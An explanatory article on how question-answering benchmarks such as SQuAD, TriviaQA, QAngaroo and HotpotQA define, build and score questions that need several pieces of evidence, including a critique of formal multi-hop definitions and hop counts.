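# Questions that need several pieces of evidence: how question-answering benchmarks define, build and test them

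## Background: how reading tests for machines work

Question answering is a task in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language. A system receives a question in ordinary words and must answer it. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that every system attempts under the same rules. Many of these questions ask for something that one sentence states outright, such as the town to which Nikola Tesla returned in 1873. Others require the system to combine facts from several sentences or documents. Large datasets of such questions date from 2017, and their designers built them mainly in reaction to the reading tests of the preceding few years.

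### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark item consists of a question, some text to answer it from, a reference answer and a scoring rule. The text may be a passage (a paragraph or document supplied with the question) or a collection that the system has to search, such as the whole of Wikipedia. The reference answer is the one that the question's author or a later checker marked as correct. In many tests it is a span, a run of consecutive words from the passage. Using spans limits what people can ask, because the passage has to contain the answer word for word, but it allows a short program to grade the answers.

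Some datasets also include supporting facts, which are the sentences or paragraphs that annotators marked as needed for the answer. *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) provides them so that researchers can train a system on the evidence as well as the answer and check whether it picked out the right sentences.

The same question can be easy or hard depending on how the system gets the text. In the distractor setting, the designers supply the needed passages mixed with distractors, which are passages outside the question's supporting evidence. Yang and colleagues mixed two needed paragraphs with eight distractors and shuffled the ten. They found the distractors by running the question through a keyword search of Wikipedia, so these paragraphs tend to share words with the question and are not easy to rule out. In the open-domain setting, the system gets the question and a large collection,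 and has to find the needed passages itself. *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) distinguishes the two settings by whether each question comes with its own set of passages that is guaranteed to be sufficient, rather than by the size of the collection.

A question-answering system can lose more accuracy in finding the right passage than in reading it. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) introduced DrQA, an early open-domain system that combined a document retriever with a document reader. When given the right passage, DrQA produced exactly the reference answer for 69.5% of the questions in SQuAD, the best-known reading test of the time. When it had to find the passage in Wikipedia first, the figure fell to 27.1%. *Open-Domain Question Answering with Pre-Constructed Question Spaces* (2020) compares the two figures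 and attributes most of the drop to the retriever.

### Scoring a short answer

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, scored answers in two ways, and many later benchmarks kept both. Exact match is all or nothing: 1 if the system's answer is identical to a reference answer, 0 if it is not. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that the system's answer contains:

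F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Before comparing answers, the scoring program drops punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If a question has several reference answers, it uses the best match. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions.

Suppose the reference is "Barack Obama" and the system answers "President Barack Obama". Exact match is 0 because of the extra word. Two of the system's three words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both words of the reference are in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is then 2 × 2/3 × 1 ÷ (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.

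Exact match underrates even human answers. When Rajpurkar and colleagues graded one person's answers against those of others, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most of the disagreements were over extra words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match underrates machine answers in the same way. In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) examined 50 SQuAD answers that had failed exact match and judged 58% of them correct in substance.

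F1 can also be too lenient. If the correct answer is "Barack Obama", the wrong answer "Michelle Obama" still scores 0.5. This would be a serious problem for numerical answers, so *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets F1 to zero whenever the numbers in the two answers differ. More recent work often uses a language model to grade answers instead. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), F1 scores converted to right-or-wrong verdicts with a lenient cut-off had a correlation of 0.451 with human judgement, while the lowest correlation for any language-model judge was 0.653. Most results from 2016 to 2019 use the older scores, and small differences in those scores deserve little weight.

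### SQuAD and the single sentence

Most later designers reacted to SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build it, Rajpurkar and colleagues showed paid online workers one Wikipedia paragraph at a time and asked them to write up to five questions about it. The workers highlighted each answer in the paragraph. The interface blocked copying and reminded them to use their own words. The dataset has 107,785 questions on 536 articles, compared with 2,640 questions in MCTest, an earlier hand-written set. A typical question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is in the paragraph's statement that it falls "under gravity".

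Workers who write a question about a single paragraph and highlight a short answer in it usually ask about the sentence that contains the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 questions by hand and found that only 13.6% involved more than one sentence. That figure includes questions where the only link is a pronoun, as when one sentence names a museum's theatre galleries and a later one says what "they" hold. Min and colleagues examined how many sentences a person would need to answer each of 50 questions. One sentence was enough for 90%, while 6% needed two and 2% needed three or more. The remaining 2% had no answer in the paragraph.

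Min and colleagues also tried this on a machine, training and testing DCN+, a strong system of the day, on only the sentence that contained the answer. It reached an F1 of 85.1, against 83.1 with the full paragraph. The comparison somewhat favors the single sentence, because selecting it in advance does part of the system's work and removes wrong answers elsewhere in the paragraph. Still, a system that does no worse without the rest of the paragraph cannot have gained much from combining its sentences.

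Systems improved quickly on SQuAD. The first baseline, a logistic regression model, had an F1 of 51.0%, and in 2019 Dua and colleagues wrote that systems had caught up with people. In the same years, researchers came to doubt what the scores meant, because adding one misleading sentence to a paragraph was enough to make many of these systems answer incorrectly.

### Many documents, one needed

One remedy was to supply more text. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* from some 95,000 questions on trivia and quiz-league websites. They gathered the evidence afterwards, so that nobody would write a question while looking at its answer. For each question, they collected about six documents from web searches and from Wikipedia articles on the people and things it names. *SearchQA* (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, 2017) similarly pairs each of 140,461 clues from the television quiz *Jeopardy!*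 with an average of 49.6 snippets from Google's results.

Most of this extra text gave more places to find the same answer. Joshi and colleagues discarded every document that did not contain the answer string, so each remaining document might answer the question on its own. Because they expected the web documents to repeat one another, they treated each pairing of a question with a web document as a separate test item. They pooled the Wikipedia documents, which averaged 1.8 per question, but their neural baseline, a SQuAD-era reader called BiDAF, still processed each document separately and then summed its confidence scores for each answer. Dunn and colleagues kept a question only if its answer appeared somewhere in the snippets, and their best baseline summed a word's scores across all its occurrences. Both methods favor repeated answers, and neither depends on combining facts from different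 documents.

Trivia questions often look more demanding than they are because they contain several clues, any one of which may be enough to answer them. One TriviaQA question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement of Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City. A document stating only that Brigham Young founded Salt Lake City is enough to answer it.

Joshi and colleagues argued that TriviaQA questions required more combining of evidence than SQuAD's. In a sample of 100 with Wikipedia evidence, 40% drew on several sentences, over three times SQuAD's share. Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, replied that most TriviaQA questions still did not require reasoning. Yang and colleagues wrote that most questions in both TriviaQA and SearchQA could be answered from a few neighbouring sentences in one paragraph.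 These critics were introducing their own datasets, but the counts do not really conflict. Of the 50 TriviaQA questions that Min and colleagues examined, 56% needed one sentence, 28% two and 4% three or more, and 12% had no answer in the documents. Among the answerable questions, about 36% needed more than one sentence, and nearly all of these needed just two. That 36% is close to the 40% that Joshi and colleagues found. TriviaQA questions therefore draw on more sentences than SQuAD questions do, but on hardly more documents.

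### Datasets meant to need several pieces, 2017 to 2019

Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, set out to create questions that require more than one document. Their collection, QAngaroo, has two parts: WikiHop, with 51,318 questions from Wikipedia, and MedHop, with 2,508 about interactions between drugs. To generate both, a program started from facts in a knowledge base (a structured store of facts). For example, it took the fact that the country of the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai is India and blanked out "India" to make a question. If the Wikipedia article on the gardens gave the answer, the program discarded the question. Otherwise it followed links from article to article, through at most three documents, until it reached some that mentioned possible answers, right or wrong. The articles along the way became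 the text for the question. The gardens' article mentions Mumbai, and Mumbai's article mentions India. The gardens' article also mentions the Arabian Sea, whose article mentions Iran, Pakistan and Somalia, which become wrong candidate answers.

This procedure meant that a machine could often guess the answer from the documents without using the question. If the article on London was among the documents, the answer was probably the United Kingdom. A baseline that used only such pairings of documents and answers scored 74.6%. Welbl and colleagues removed the worst cases, which lowered the baseline's score to 36.7% and cut the training set from about 528,000 questions to 44,000.

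Questions built from a chain of documents did not always require the whole chain. Crowd workers reviewed WikiHop questions alongside the linked documents. Of the questions whose answers were supported by the text, they judged that 44.1% needed only one document. In one question about a man's country of citizenship, the chain led through his birthplace to Poland, but the first document already described him as "a Polish footballer".

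Welbl and colleagues therefore set aside a validated test set of questions that most workers thought needed several documents. They then removed every document that mentioned no candidate answer, which can include the first document in the chain of evidence. BiDAF's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 44.6% on the full test set, but only from 59.8% to 57.7% on the validated one, so the model relied little on the removed documents even for questions that people thought needed several.

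Talmor and Berant built the 34,689 questions in ComplexWebQuestions by taking simple questions that came with formal database queries, extending the queries automatically, and paying workers to rephrase the results as natural English. One question asks which city hosted Euro 2012 and is the birthplace of the author of *Without End*. A system can look up authors of books with that title (Ken Follett and Adam Zagajewski), find their birthplaces (Cardiff and Lviv), and keep the one that is also on the list of host cities, Lviv. Splitting questions this way raised the accuracy of Talmor and Berant's system from 20.8% to 27.5%, while people working under a time limit answered 63.0% correctly.

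However, the text here is the open web, and the method does not rule out pages that state the final answer directly. Talmor and Berant relied on such pages for questions with a superlative or a comparison, which make up about a tenth of the total. They also conceded that generating questions automatically produces an artificial mix of questions.

In *Looking Beyond the Surface*, Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018) studied questions whose evidence is spread over several sentences of one paragraph. They had reason to expect these questions to be harder, because systems had correctly answered about 83% of the MCTest questions that needed one sentence and about 60% of those that needed several. Their dataset, MultiRC, has roughly 6,000 questions on 871 paragraphs. Each question has several answer options, any number of which may be right. For example, one question asks what human children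 learn by playing games and sports. The evidence is in two consecutive sentences, the first about learning to follow rules and the second about learning to work together, and a correct option combines the two.

MultiRC's designers tested directly whether each question needed more than one sentence. Each question's writer listed the sentences needed to answer it. Other workers then saw the question with just one of those sentences and said whether they could answer it. If a majority said yes for any sentence, the designers discarded the question. This check is stricter than any in SQuAD or TriviaQA, but it covers only the listed sentences, and a question may pass just because a second sentence is needed to explain a pronoun.

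Yang and colleagues argued that QAngaroo and ComplexWebQuestions lacked variety because their questions started from a knowledge base and were limited to the relations it stored. For HotpotQA, released in 2018, they instead had people write questions from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. A year later, Dua and colleagues returned to single passages with DROP, whose questions require a system to find details in the passage and count, sort or subtract them.

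## What makes a question need several pieces of evidence

Designers of these datasets count evidence in different units. The MultiRC team counted sentences, the HotpotQA team counted paragraphs, and the QAngaroo team counted whole documents. A question that needs two pieces of evidence when counted in sentences may therefore need only one when counted in paragraphs. In 2022 Mavi and colleagues observed that nobody had given a general definition, and proposed one that does not specify the unit. Their definition is a good starting point, although taken literally, it also includes questions that a single sentence can answer.

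### A formal definition and its gap

Mavi and colleagues call a piece of evidence a context. Depending on the task, a context may be a sentence, a document, an image or one entry in a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts about named things. Let q be the question, C the set of contexts available for it and a the answer. The question is multi-hop if C contains a set of contexts

P = {p₁, …, pₖ}, with k > 1, such that P ⊨ (a answers q)

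The symbol ⊨ stands for entailment, which here means that if everything in P is true, a must be the answer. If C contains no such set, a system should report that it cannot answer the question from the material. Mavi and colleagues included the condition k > 1 to exclude questions that one context can answer.

Any question that one context can answer still meets the condition, as long as C contains at least one other context, because extra premises never undo an entailment. If p₁ alone entails the answer, so does p₁ together with any other context. For example, one sentence answers the SQuAD question about what causes precipitation to fall. Pairing that sentence with one about Nikola Tesla gives two contexts that together entail the answer, so the question meets the condition.

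The definition therefore needs a second condition, that no single context in C entails the answer by itself. A multi-evidence question is then one that can be answered from several units of evidence together but not from any single unit in the available material. Most researchers call such questions multi-hop, though some use that name only for questions whose steps form a chain.

It might seem enough to require that P have no spare members, so that removing any one of them breaks the entailment. An example from Mavi and colleagues shows why this is too weak. The question is who was president of the United States in the year World War II began, and the material may include three sentences:

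- s₁: World War II began in 1939.
- s₂: Franklin D. Roosevelt was the US president in 1939.
- s₃: Roosevelt, who was president when the war started, was unwilling to do something or other.

Suppose the material contains only s₁ and s₂. s₁ gives a year but no president, and s₂ gives a president but doesn't mention the war, so the question needs both. If we add s₃, which answers the question alone, the pair {s₁, s₂} still answers it only when both sentences are kept, but the pair is no longer needed, so the question is no longer a multi-evidence question. The second condition therefore has to cover everything in C, including sentences that the question's author never looked at. Mavi and colleagues listed this problem among the difficulties of building a dataset and warned that it is worse in the open-domain setting, but they left it out of the formula.

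*HopWeaver* (2025), which presents a system that writes multi-hop questions automatically, does include such conditions in its definitions. It treats each fact as a relation between two entities and a bridge question as a path of such facts. Under its "no-shortcut" constraint, no document may directly link two entities that are not neighbours on the path. This rules out s₃, which links the war directly to Roosevelt. But as written, the constraint allows one document to contain both s₁ and s₂.

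For comparison questions, *HopWeaver* requires that no document state both facts being compared. In one example, the question is which composer was born first, Mihály Mosonyi or Franz Liszt, so no document may give both birth dates. This requirement still allows a document that says Liszt was older without giving either date. The simpler condition that no single unit entails the answer excludes both kinds of document.

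*XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026), a version of HotpotQA that mixes languages, defines a question as strictly multi-hop if it needs at least two stages of inference and no self-contained smaller part of its annotated evidence is enough to answer it. Checking this would reveal unnecessary parts of the annotated evidence, but not s₃ in one of the distractors.

### The unit and the material

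Whether a question needs several pieces of evidence depends on whether a piece is a sentence, a paragraph or a document. If s₁ and s₂ are in the same encyclopedia article, the question about the president needs two sentences but only one article. Fewer questions generally qualify when the pieces are larger, because if one sentence is enough to answer a question, so are the paragraph and the document that contain it. A question that needs several documents also needs several paragraphs and several sentences, but many questions that need several sentences need only one document.

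If a piece of evidence could be as small as the span "in 1939", which entails almost nothing alone, nearly every question would need several pieces, and the category would exclude very few questions. Even a sentence can contain more than one fact. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey*, note that a single sentence can express several meanings and so supply several premises. For instance, "World War II began in 1939, when Roosevelt was president" contains both of the facts in the example. A reader may still have to combine them, but needs to find only one sentence.

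Systems that search a collection before answering often work with chunks, slices of text of roughly a set length. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026), which is about generating test questions for such systems, applies the repaired definition to chunks. Under its rule, a question is not multi-hop if any single chunk fully answers it. The checker may not use outside knowledge and must mark doubtful cases as not multi-hop.

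The length of a chunk is a technical choice, though. *Dhārā Bench* (Nagendra, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), a search benchmark built on classical Indian texts and modern studies of them, cuts prose into chunks of up to about 1,800 characters. If the chunks were half as long, some questions that one chunk now answers would need two, with no change to the question or the source.

Whether a question needs several pieces of evidence depends on the available material as much as on the unit. s₁ alone is not enough to answer the question about the president. Adding s₂ makes it a multi-evidence question, and adding s₃ makes it a single-evidence question. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) trains models on a similar progression. Each question comes with a series of contexts that starts with partial evidence, then becomes sufficient, and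 ends with redundant support. The model must decline to answer until the evidence is sufficient, then keep its answer when more text is added.

Whether a question needs several pieces of evidence therefore depends on the collection of text as well as the question. A question may need two of the ten paragraphs in HotpotQA's distractor setting but only one sentence in the open-domain setting, if another Wikipedia article states the combined fact.

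### What counts as a hop

Researchers often describe questions as two-hop or four-hop, as though a hop were a standard measure. Mavi and colleagues define a hop as one step of a reasoning chain. They put the contexts in P in order and count each move from one context to the next, plus the move from the last context to the answer, so k contexts make k hops. This definition suits the question about the president, where the reader uses the year found in s₁ to know what to look for in s₂, but it suits comparison questions less well, because Liszt's birth date does not help the reader find Mosonyi's. Mavi and colleagues also say that each intermediate conclusion in multi-step reasoning is a necessary premise for the next. Yet their list of multi-hop types includes a comparison question, whether Argentina or Brazil has won more football World Cups, in which neither country's total is a premise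 for the other's.

Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, wanted a way to count hops that people could apply consistently while marking errors in the reasoning of six language models. They counted the distinct documents from which a model takes evidence, however much it takes from each. Repeated mentions of one person in one article therefore do not add hops. Agreement between their annotators rose as they refined the scheme, though they changed other categories at the same time. The count also ignores the number of facts needed from each document, so a question that requires a system to find five numbers in one article and subtract them has one hop. The paper's introduction defines a hop more loosely, as any move from one piece of information to another, where a single fact counts as a piece.

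Barati and colleagues count stages of inference. At each stage, the reader draws a conclusion from the question, any earlier conclusions and a block of evidence, which may contain several sentences. Comparing two birth dates might then take a single stage, since the reader can consider both dates at once.

*HopRefusalBench* (2026), a test of whether search systems refuse when they should, defines a hop as a real-world relation between one entity and the next. A relation counts only if the question's wording would force a solver to follow it, even if the designers intended it as part of the path.

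Applied to the two running examples, the definitions give different counts:

| Definition | One hop is | US president when the war began (both facts in one article) | Liszt or Mosonyi (one date in each of two articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mavi and colleagues, with sentences as contexts | a step from one context to the next or to the answer | 2 | 2 |
| Yadav and colleagues | a distinct document that supplies evidence | 1 | 2 |
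| Barati and colleagues | a stage of inference | 2 | 1, if one stage covers both dates |
| *HopRefusalBench* | a relation that the question forces the solver to follow | 2 | unclear, as the relations form no path |

None of these counts can replace testing whether a single unit is enough to answer the question. If s₃ is in the material, the wording of the question about the president still contains two relations, and *HopRefusalBench*'s rule still yields two hops, but a reader can answer from one sentence. A hop count is informative only if readers are told what was counted.

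### Neighbouring kinds of question

Several other kinds of question overlap with multi-evidence questions, and people easily confuse them.

A single-passage question has all its evidence in one passage, but may need several sentences from it. For example, the MultiRC question about children's games and sports needs two pieces of evidence if each sentence counts as a piece, but only one if each paragraph does.

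A non-factoid question is one that calls for a long answer, such as an explanation or a set of instructions, where a factoid question calls for a name, a date or a short phrase. Bolotova, Blinov and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Factoid Question-Answering Taxonomy*, sorted these questions into six categories by the structure of the answer that people expect:

- instruction: a series of steps;
- reason: a list of reasons with evidence;
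- evidence-based: a factual description, like an encyclopedia entry;
- comparison: a list of differences or similarities;
- experience: advice drawn from people's personal experiences;
- debate: arguments for and against.

These categories describe the form of the answer, not how many sources it takes to write one. In their study, volunteers wrote questions and then rated the text that Google's results page offered as an answer. One volunteer asked why the flowers of a peace lily were turning brown, and gave the top rating to a single snippet explaining that the blossoms change colour as they age. Another asked a question in the comparison category, how organic vegetable seeds are better than regular ones, and a single snippet again got the top rating. A comparison therefore does not always need a separate source for each side.

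Other non-factoid questions need several sources. Bolotova-Baranova, Blinov and colleagues built the *WikiHowQA* benchmark for these because, they argue, a summary of one web page is often not enough. Both short and long answers can therefore need either one source or several. The precipitation question has a short answer and needs one source, the president question has a short answer and can need two, the peace lily question has a long answer and needs one, and WikiHowQA's questions have long answers and need several.

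Some classifications do not separate the two properties. *WildSEEK* (2026) divides part of its user queries into factoid ones, which seek verifiable information, and analytical ones, which require reasoning or synthesis "beyond simple factual retrieval". The question of whether Liszt or Mosonyi was older has a verifiable one-word answer, but it is also a comparison, which *WildSEEK* lists as analytical. *Typed-RAG* (2025), a system that handles each type of non-factoid question differently, collects information separately for each side of a comparison. It treats evidence-based questions as having a single aspect, although the facts about one aspect can be scattered over several documents.

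A question may also have many relevant sources and need only one. Nagendra and colleagues include the question "What is Jatharagni?", a Sanskrit term for the digestive fire, and their experts marked 21 chunks as relevant to it. Their keyword search ranked one of these chunks first, but its top 20 results included none of the other 20. Someone who only wants to know what the word means could well stop at that first chunk. The relevance labels do not show whether that chunk is enough, because the experts judged each chunk separately.

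A question about a long document can be difficult because the right page is hard to find, even if answering it doesn't require combining information from several pages. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,000 questions about real PDF files. Two-thirds of them concern tables and complex page layouts in documents that average 102 pages, and annotators cited a single page for 84.6% of this group.

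Finally, a question can take many steps but start from one fact. An article says that Liszt was born on 22 October 1811, and the question asks for the day of the week. To get Tuesday, a reader has to count years, leap years and days and divide by seven. These steps rely on one sentence from the article and the rules of the calendar. If those rules count as evidence, the question needs several pieces. Mavi and colleagues' formula leaves out general knowledge, though they note that P could draw on it. OpenBookQA, a dataset of science questions, uses a collection of science facts and a store of common knowledge as its two contexts. Designers therefore have to decide whether to count what everybody is supposed to know as evidence.

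### The Mother Love Bone question

The first example in the paper by Yang and colleagues is a question that one paragraph nearly answers. It asks for the former band of the member of Mother Love Bone, a Seattle rock group, who died just before the release of "Apple". The answer is Malfunkshun, and the question comes with two paragraphs:

- The paragraph on *Return to Olympus* says that this is Malfunkshun's only album. By the time it appeared, the band's singer, Andrew Wood, was dead. He had gone on to join Mother Love Bone, and an overdose killed him in 1990.
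- The paragraph on Mother Love Bone says that Wood was its frontman and died only days before the scheduled release of its debut album, "Apple".

A reader is meant to learn from the Mother Love Bone paragraph that the dead member is Wood, then find his earlier band in the album paragraph. But a reader can guess the answer from the album paragraph alone, which describes Malfunkshun's singer as later being in Mother Love Bone and dying. The Mother Love Bone paragraph confirms that Wood is the right man, but a reader can't guess the answer from it alone because Malfunkshun doesn't appear in it.

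The album paragraph does not strictly entail the answer, because it doesn't mention "Apple" and the question could therefore concern someone else. If "Apple" had come out in 1995, a week after the band's drummer died, every statement in the album paragraph would still be true, but the answer would be the drummer's former band. Yu and colleagues call an inference deductive if its conclusion must be true when its premises are, and defeasible if the conclusion is only probable and new information could overturn it. The inference from the album paragraph to Malfunkshun is defeasible but very safe, since few bands lose two members within a few years.

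The question therefore needs two paragraphs if the text must strictly entail the answer, but only one if a safe guess is enough. Strict entailment seems the better standard for a definition, but applied without limits it excludes too much. It would make even this question unanswerable, because neither paragraph says that Wood had no other earlier band. The Mother Love Bone paragraph also says that "Apple" came out a few months after the planned date, so Wood died "just before" its release only in a loose sense.

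A workable compromise is to accept the question's assumptions and then require the evidence to entail the answer. The Mother Love Bone question assumes that exactly one member died just before the release and that he had one former band. Given those assumptions and an ordinary reading of "just before", the two paragraphs together entail the answer, Malfunkshun. The album paragraph alone does not show that Wood is the member the question describes, so by this standard the question needs several pieces of evidence.

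The same standard excludes some questions that mention two things. Yang and colleagues considered asking whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK. The wording implies that only one of them is, so the article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer it. They preferred to ask whether the two bands are from the same country, which requires finding out where both come from.

### Cited evidence and necessary evidence

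The supporting facts for the Mother Love Bone question are five sentences, two from the album paragraph and three from the band paragraph. One says that Mother Love Bone was an American rock band that formed in Seattle in 1987. The paragraph's title already names the band, and the question does not ask about its nationality or home town, so a reader doesn't need this sentence. The supporting facts listed for a question are together enough to answer it, but a reader may not need all of them.

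In VELD-QA, 1,538 of the 10,000 table and layout questions have citations to more than one page. Sourati and colleagues say this count measures how much evidence the annotators recorded and does not prove that each cited element is necessary. If one of two cited pages repeats the other, the question needs only one page.

For 34 of Nagendra and colleagues' 325 questions, experts listed groups of passages. Each group is enough to answer the whole question, but only if no passage is left out. One question asks what the boy Nachiketa requested as his first boon in the *Kaṭha Upaniṣad*, and how Yama, the god of death, replied. The request appears in a verse and again in a commentary on it, and so does the reply. Answering the question takes one passage for the request and one for the reply, so there are four possible pairs. A plain list of what is relevant would contain all four passages, which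 would make the question seem to need twice as much evidence as it does.

These groups make the repaired definition easy to check, because a question needs several chunks if each of its groups contains at least two. Of the 401 groups, 35 contain one chunk, 340 contain two, 24 contain three and two contain four. The 34 questions with a one-chunk group are therefore single-evidence questions by the repaired definition, although Nagendra and colleagues labelled them all either composite or multi-hop. Nagendra and colleagues also do not claim to have found every group, so an unrecorded chunk might answer some of the remaining questions alone.

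A composite question combines two or more independent questions, while a multi-hop question links facts across people or events. Both kinds can need several chunks, but only the second fits the narrower sense of "multi-hop", in which one fact leads to another.

The groups in Dhārā Bench are also evidence against the common simplifying assumption that each question has only one evidence set. *FaithRL* (2026), which is about training models to reason from evidence, defines this set as the smallest part of a knowledge base needed to answer the question. It assumes the set is unique because designers of multi-hop tasks intend a single reasoning chain. Dhārā Bench's 15 multi-hop questions have 71 groups in total, almost five each, and its 19 composite questions have 330. Its texts come with translations and commentaries that repeat one another, so they may be an extreme case, but repetition is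 also common on the web and in any large encyclopedia.

A question can therefore need several pieces of evidence without needing any particular piece. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls a piece of evidence conceptually necessary if removing it leaves no sufficient path to the answer in the rest of the material. None of the four passages about Nachiketa is necessary, since each has a substitute, but the question still needs two of them. If two separate pieces are each necessary, however, every route to the answer includes both, so the question is a multi-evidence question.

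Tao and colleagues contrast conceptual necessity with behavioural necessity, which depends on the model. A piece of evidence is behaviourally necessary for a model if the model answers correctly with the full material and fails when that piece is missing. The Mother Love Bone paragraph is conceptually necessary within its pair, because the album paragraph does not establish who died before "Apple" came out. But it would not be behaviourally necessary for a model that guessed Malfunkshun without it or remembered the answer from training. Barati and colleagues likewise treat the results of removing evidence as estimates for a particular model, not as logical proof about the question.

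## HotpotQA: facts in two documents

A program picked the two paragraphs for the Mother Love Bone question before anyone wrote the question. In early trials, Yang and colleagues had given workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but for most sets it was hard to think of a sensible question that used every paragraph. They therefore looked for pairs of paragraphs with something in common and asked workers to write a question about each pair. This produced 112,779 questions, which researchers in 2026 still use to train and test systems.

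### From links to questions

Yang and colleagues used the first paragraph of each article in a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 October 2017, because it often holds much of what people would want to ask about. A link in such a paragraph usually reflects some relation between two things, so they built a graph with an arrow from article a to article b whenever the first paragraph of a links to b. Each arrow gives a possible pair of paragraphs.

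Yang and colleagues give the example of a question asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. The question doesn't name Thom Yorke, but a reader has to identify him to know which article to check for the date of birth. They call Yorke the bridge entity.

Many links lead to poor questions. Articles often link to countries they have little to do with, and few workers can write a good question about a technical subject such as IPv4, an internet protocol. Yang and colleagues therefore allowed only certain articles as b. They drew up 591 categories from lists of popular Wikipedia pages, sampled pairs from each category, and checked by hand whether someone could ask a multi-hop question about each pair. They kept the categories where this was usually possible.

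For comparison questions, Yang and colleagues compiled 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and the program drew two entries at random from the same list instead of using links. Given Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, a worker might ask which of them had played for more NBA teams. The program offered a linked pair three times out of four and a pair from a list otherwise. It requested a yes/no question for half of the list pairs and a question answered by a span of text for the other half.

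The yes/no form makes the question about Iron Maiden and AC/DC depend on facts about both bands, because a reader who knows only that Iron Maiden is British can't say whether the two are from the same country. With different wording, one fact can be enough. A reader who learns only that AC/DC is Australian can answer no to "Are both bands from the UK?" Yang and colleagues list "Are both" among the common openings of questions in their dataset. A system can also guess the answer to any yes/no question and be right about half the time.

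The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw both paragraphs, wrote a question that was supposed to need both, gave the answer, and marked the sentences they had used. These sentences became the supporting facts. Workers had to use complete names so that the question would still make sense to someone who couldn't see the paragraphs.

In MultiRC, other workers checked every question by trying to answer it from one sentence at a time. Yang and colleagues describe no such check on every HotpotQA question. They paid bonuses to the workers who wrote the most questions and to those who wrote the most per hour. Both bonuses rewarded quantity, which may have encouraged questions that need only one paragraph, because those are quicker to write.

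### Easy, medium and hard

Yang and colleagues added the difficulty labels afterwards, in two steps. First, they looked for questions that needed only one paragraph by reading about three to ten questions from each of the most productive workers. If nearly all of a worker's sampled questions needed only one paragraph, they marked everything that worker had written as easy. They labelled 18,089 questions this way. Because they judged workers rather than individual questions, some of the questions marked easy do need both paragraphs. The most productive workers had written over 70% of the dataset. Yang and colleagues didn't check the other workers' questions in this way, so some one-paragraph questions probably weren't marked easy.

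They used a model to sort the other 94,690 questions by difficulty. They divided the questions into three parts, trained the model on two and tested it on the third, then repeated this until it had attempted every question. The model answered 56,814 of them, or 60%, correctly and with high confidence, and these became the medium questions. The remaining 37,876 became the hard questions. Of these, 15,661 went into the training set along with all the easy and medium questions. The rest formed a development set, which researchers use to check their systems while building them, and two test sets, one for the distractor setting and one for the open-domain setting. These three sets have 7,405 questions each.

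"Hard" therefore meant hard for one model in 2018. The medium questions needed several pieces of evidence about as often as the hard ones did. Yang and colleagues inspected samples by hand and judged 93.3% of the medium questions and 92.0% of the hard questions in the development set to be multi-hop. Finding the evidence was also about as difficult. In samples of 1,000, their keyword search ranked the needed paragraphs 288th on average for medium questions, 304th for development questions and 286th for test questions. The clearest difference was in questions asking for something with several properties at once, which made up 32% of the medium sample but only 15% of the development sample, evidently because the model had learned to handle many of them.

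A model will seldom give the reference answer with confidence if that answer is wrong or if several others would do just as well. The filter tends to class such questions as hard, so the development and test sets probably contain a higher proportion of them than the dataset as a whole.

### The kinds of reasoning

Yang and colleagues read 100 questions from the development and test sets and sorted them by the reasoning they required:

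- **Finding a bridge entity (42).** One question asks which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, a college basketball tournament, plays for. The tournament's paragraph names Buddy Hield, and Hield's own paragraph gives his team as the Sacramento Kings.
- **Comparing two things (27).** Did the rock bands LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members? Each paragraph lists three names, so the answer is yes.
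- **Checking several properties (15).** Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates, a baseball team, had the nickname "The Cobra"? One paragraph lists Dave Parker among the former Pirates, and the other gives Parker's nickname.
- **Inferring a property through something related (6).** One question asks for the city where Marine Air Control Group 28 is located. A paragraph on a squadron with the same number gives its base as Cherry Point, and the paragraph on Cherry Point places it in Havelock, North Carolina.
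- **Other reasoning with more than two supporting facts (2).** A Japanese electronics chain took its name from the town and ward of Yodobashi, and the question asks which other towns merged into that ward.

Of the remaining eight questions, six needed only one paragraph and two had no answer in the text. The count of six is a judgement based on reading the questions. Later tests with models that saw only one paragraph suggest that the true share of questions needing only one is higher.

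These percentages are rough because they come from only 100 questions, and the 42% could easily be off by ten points. The share of comparison questions is probably a little high, because the baseline's overall score on the development set falls between its bridge and comparison scores at a point that implies about a fifth of the questions are comparisons.

The word "bridge" also has two uses here. In the list above, it describes questions where the reader must identify an unnamed thing before looking up the answer. In the dataset and most published results, it describes every question written about a linked pair, whatever reasoning it needs. The question about The Cobra is a bridge question in that broader sense, but it doesn't require a chain. A reader could list former Pirates and people called The Cobra, in either order, and look for the name on both lists. A reported score on HotpotQA's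 bridge questions covers some questions of this kind.

### Scoring the answer and the evidence together

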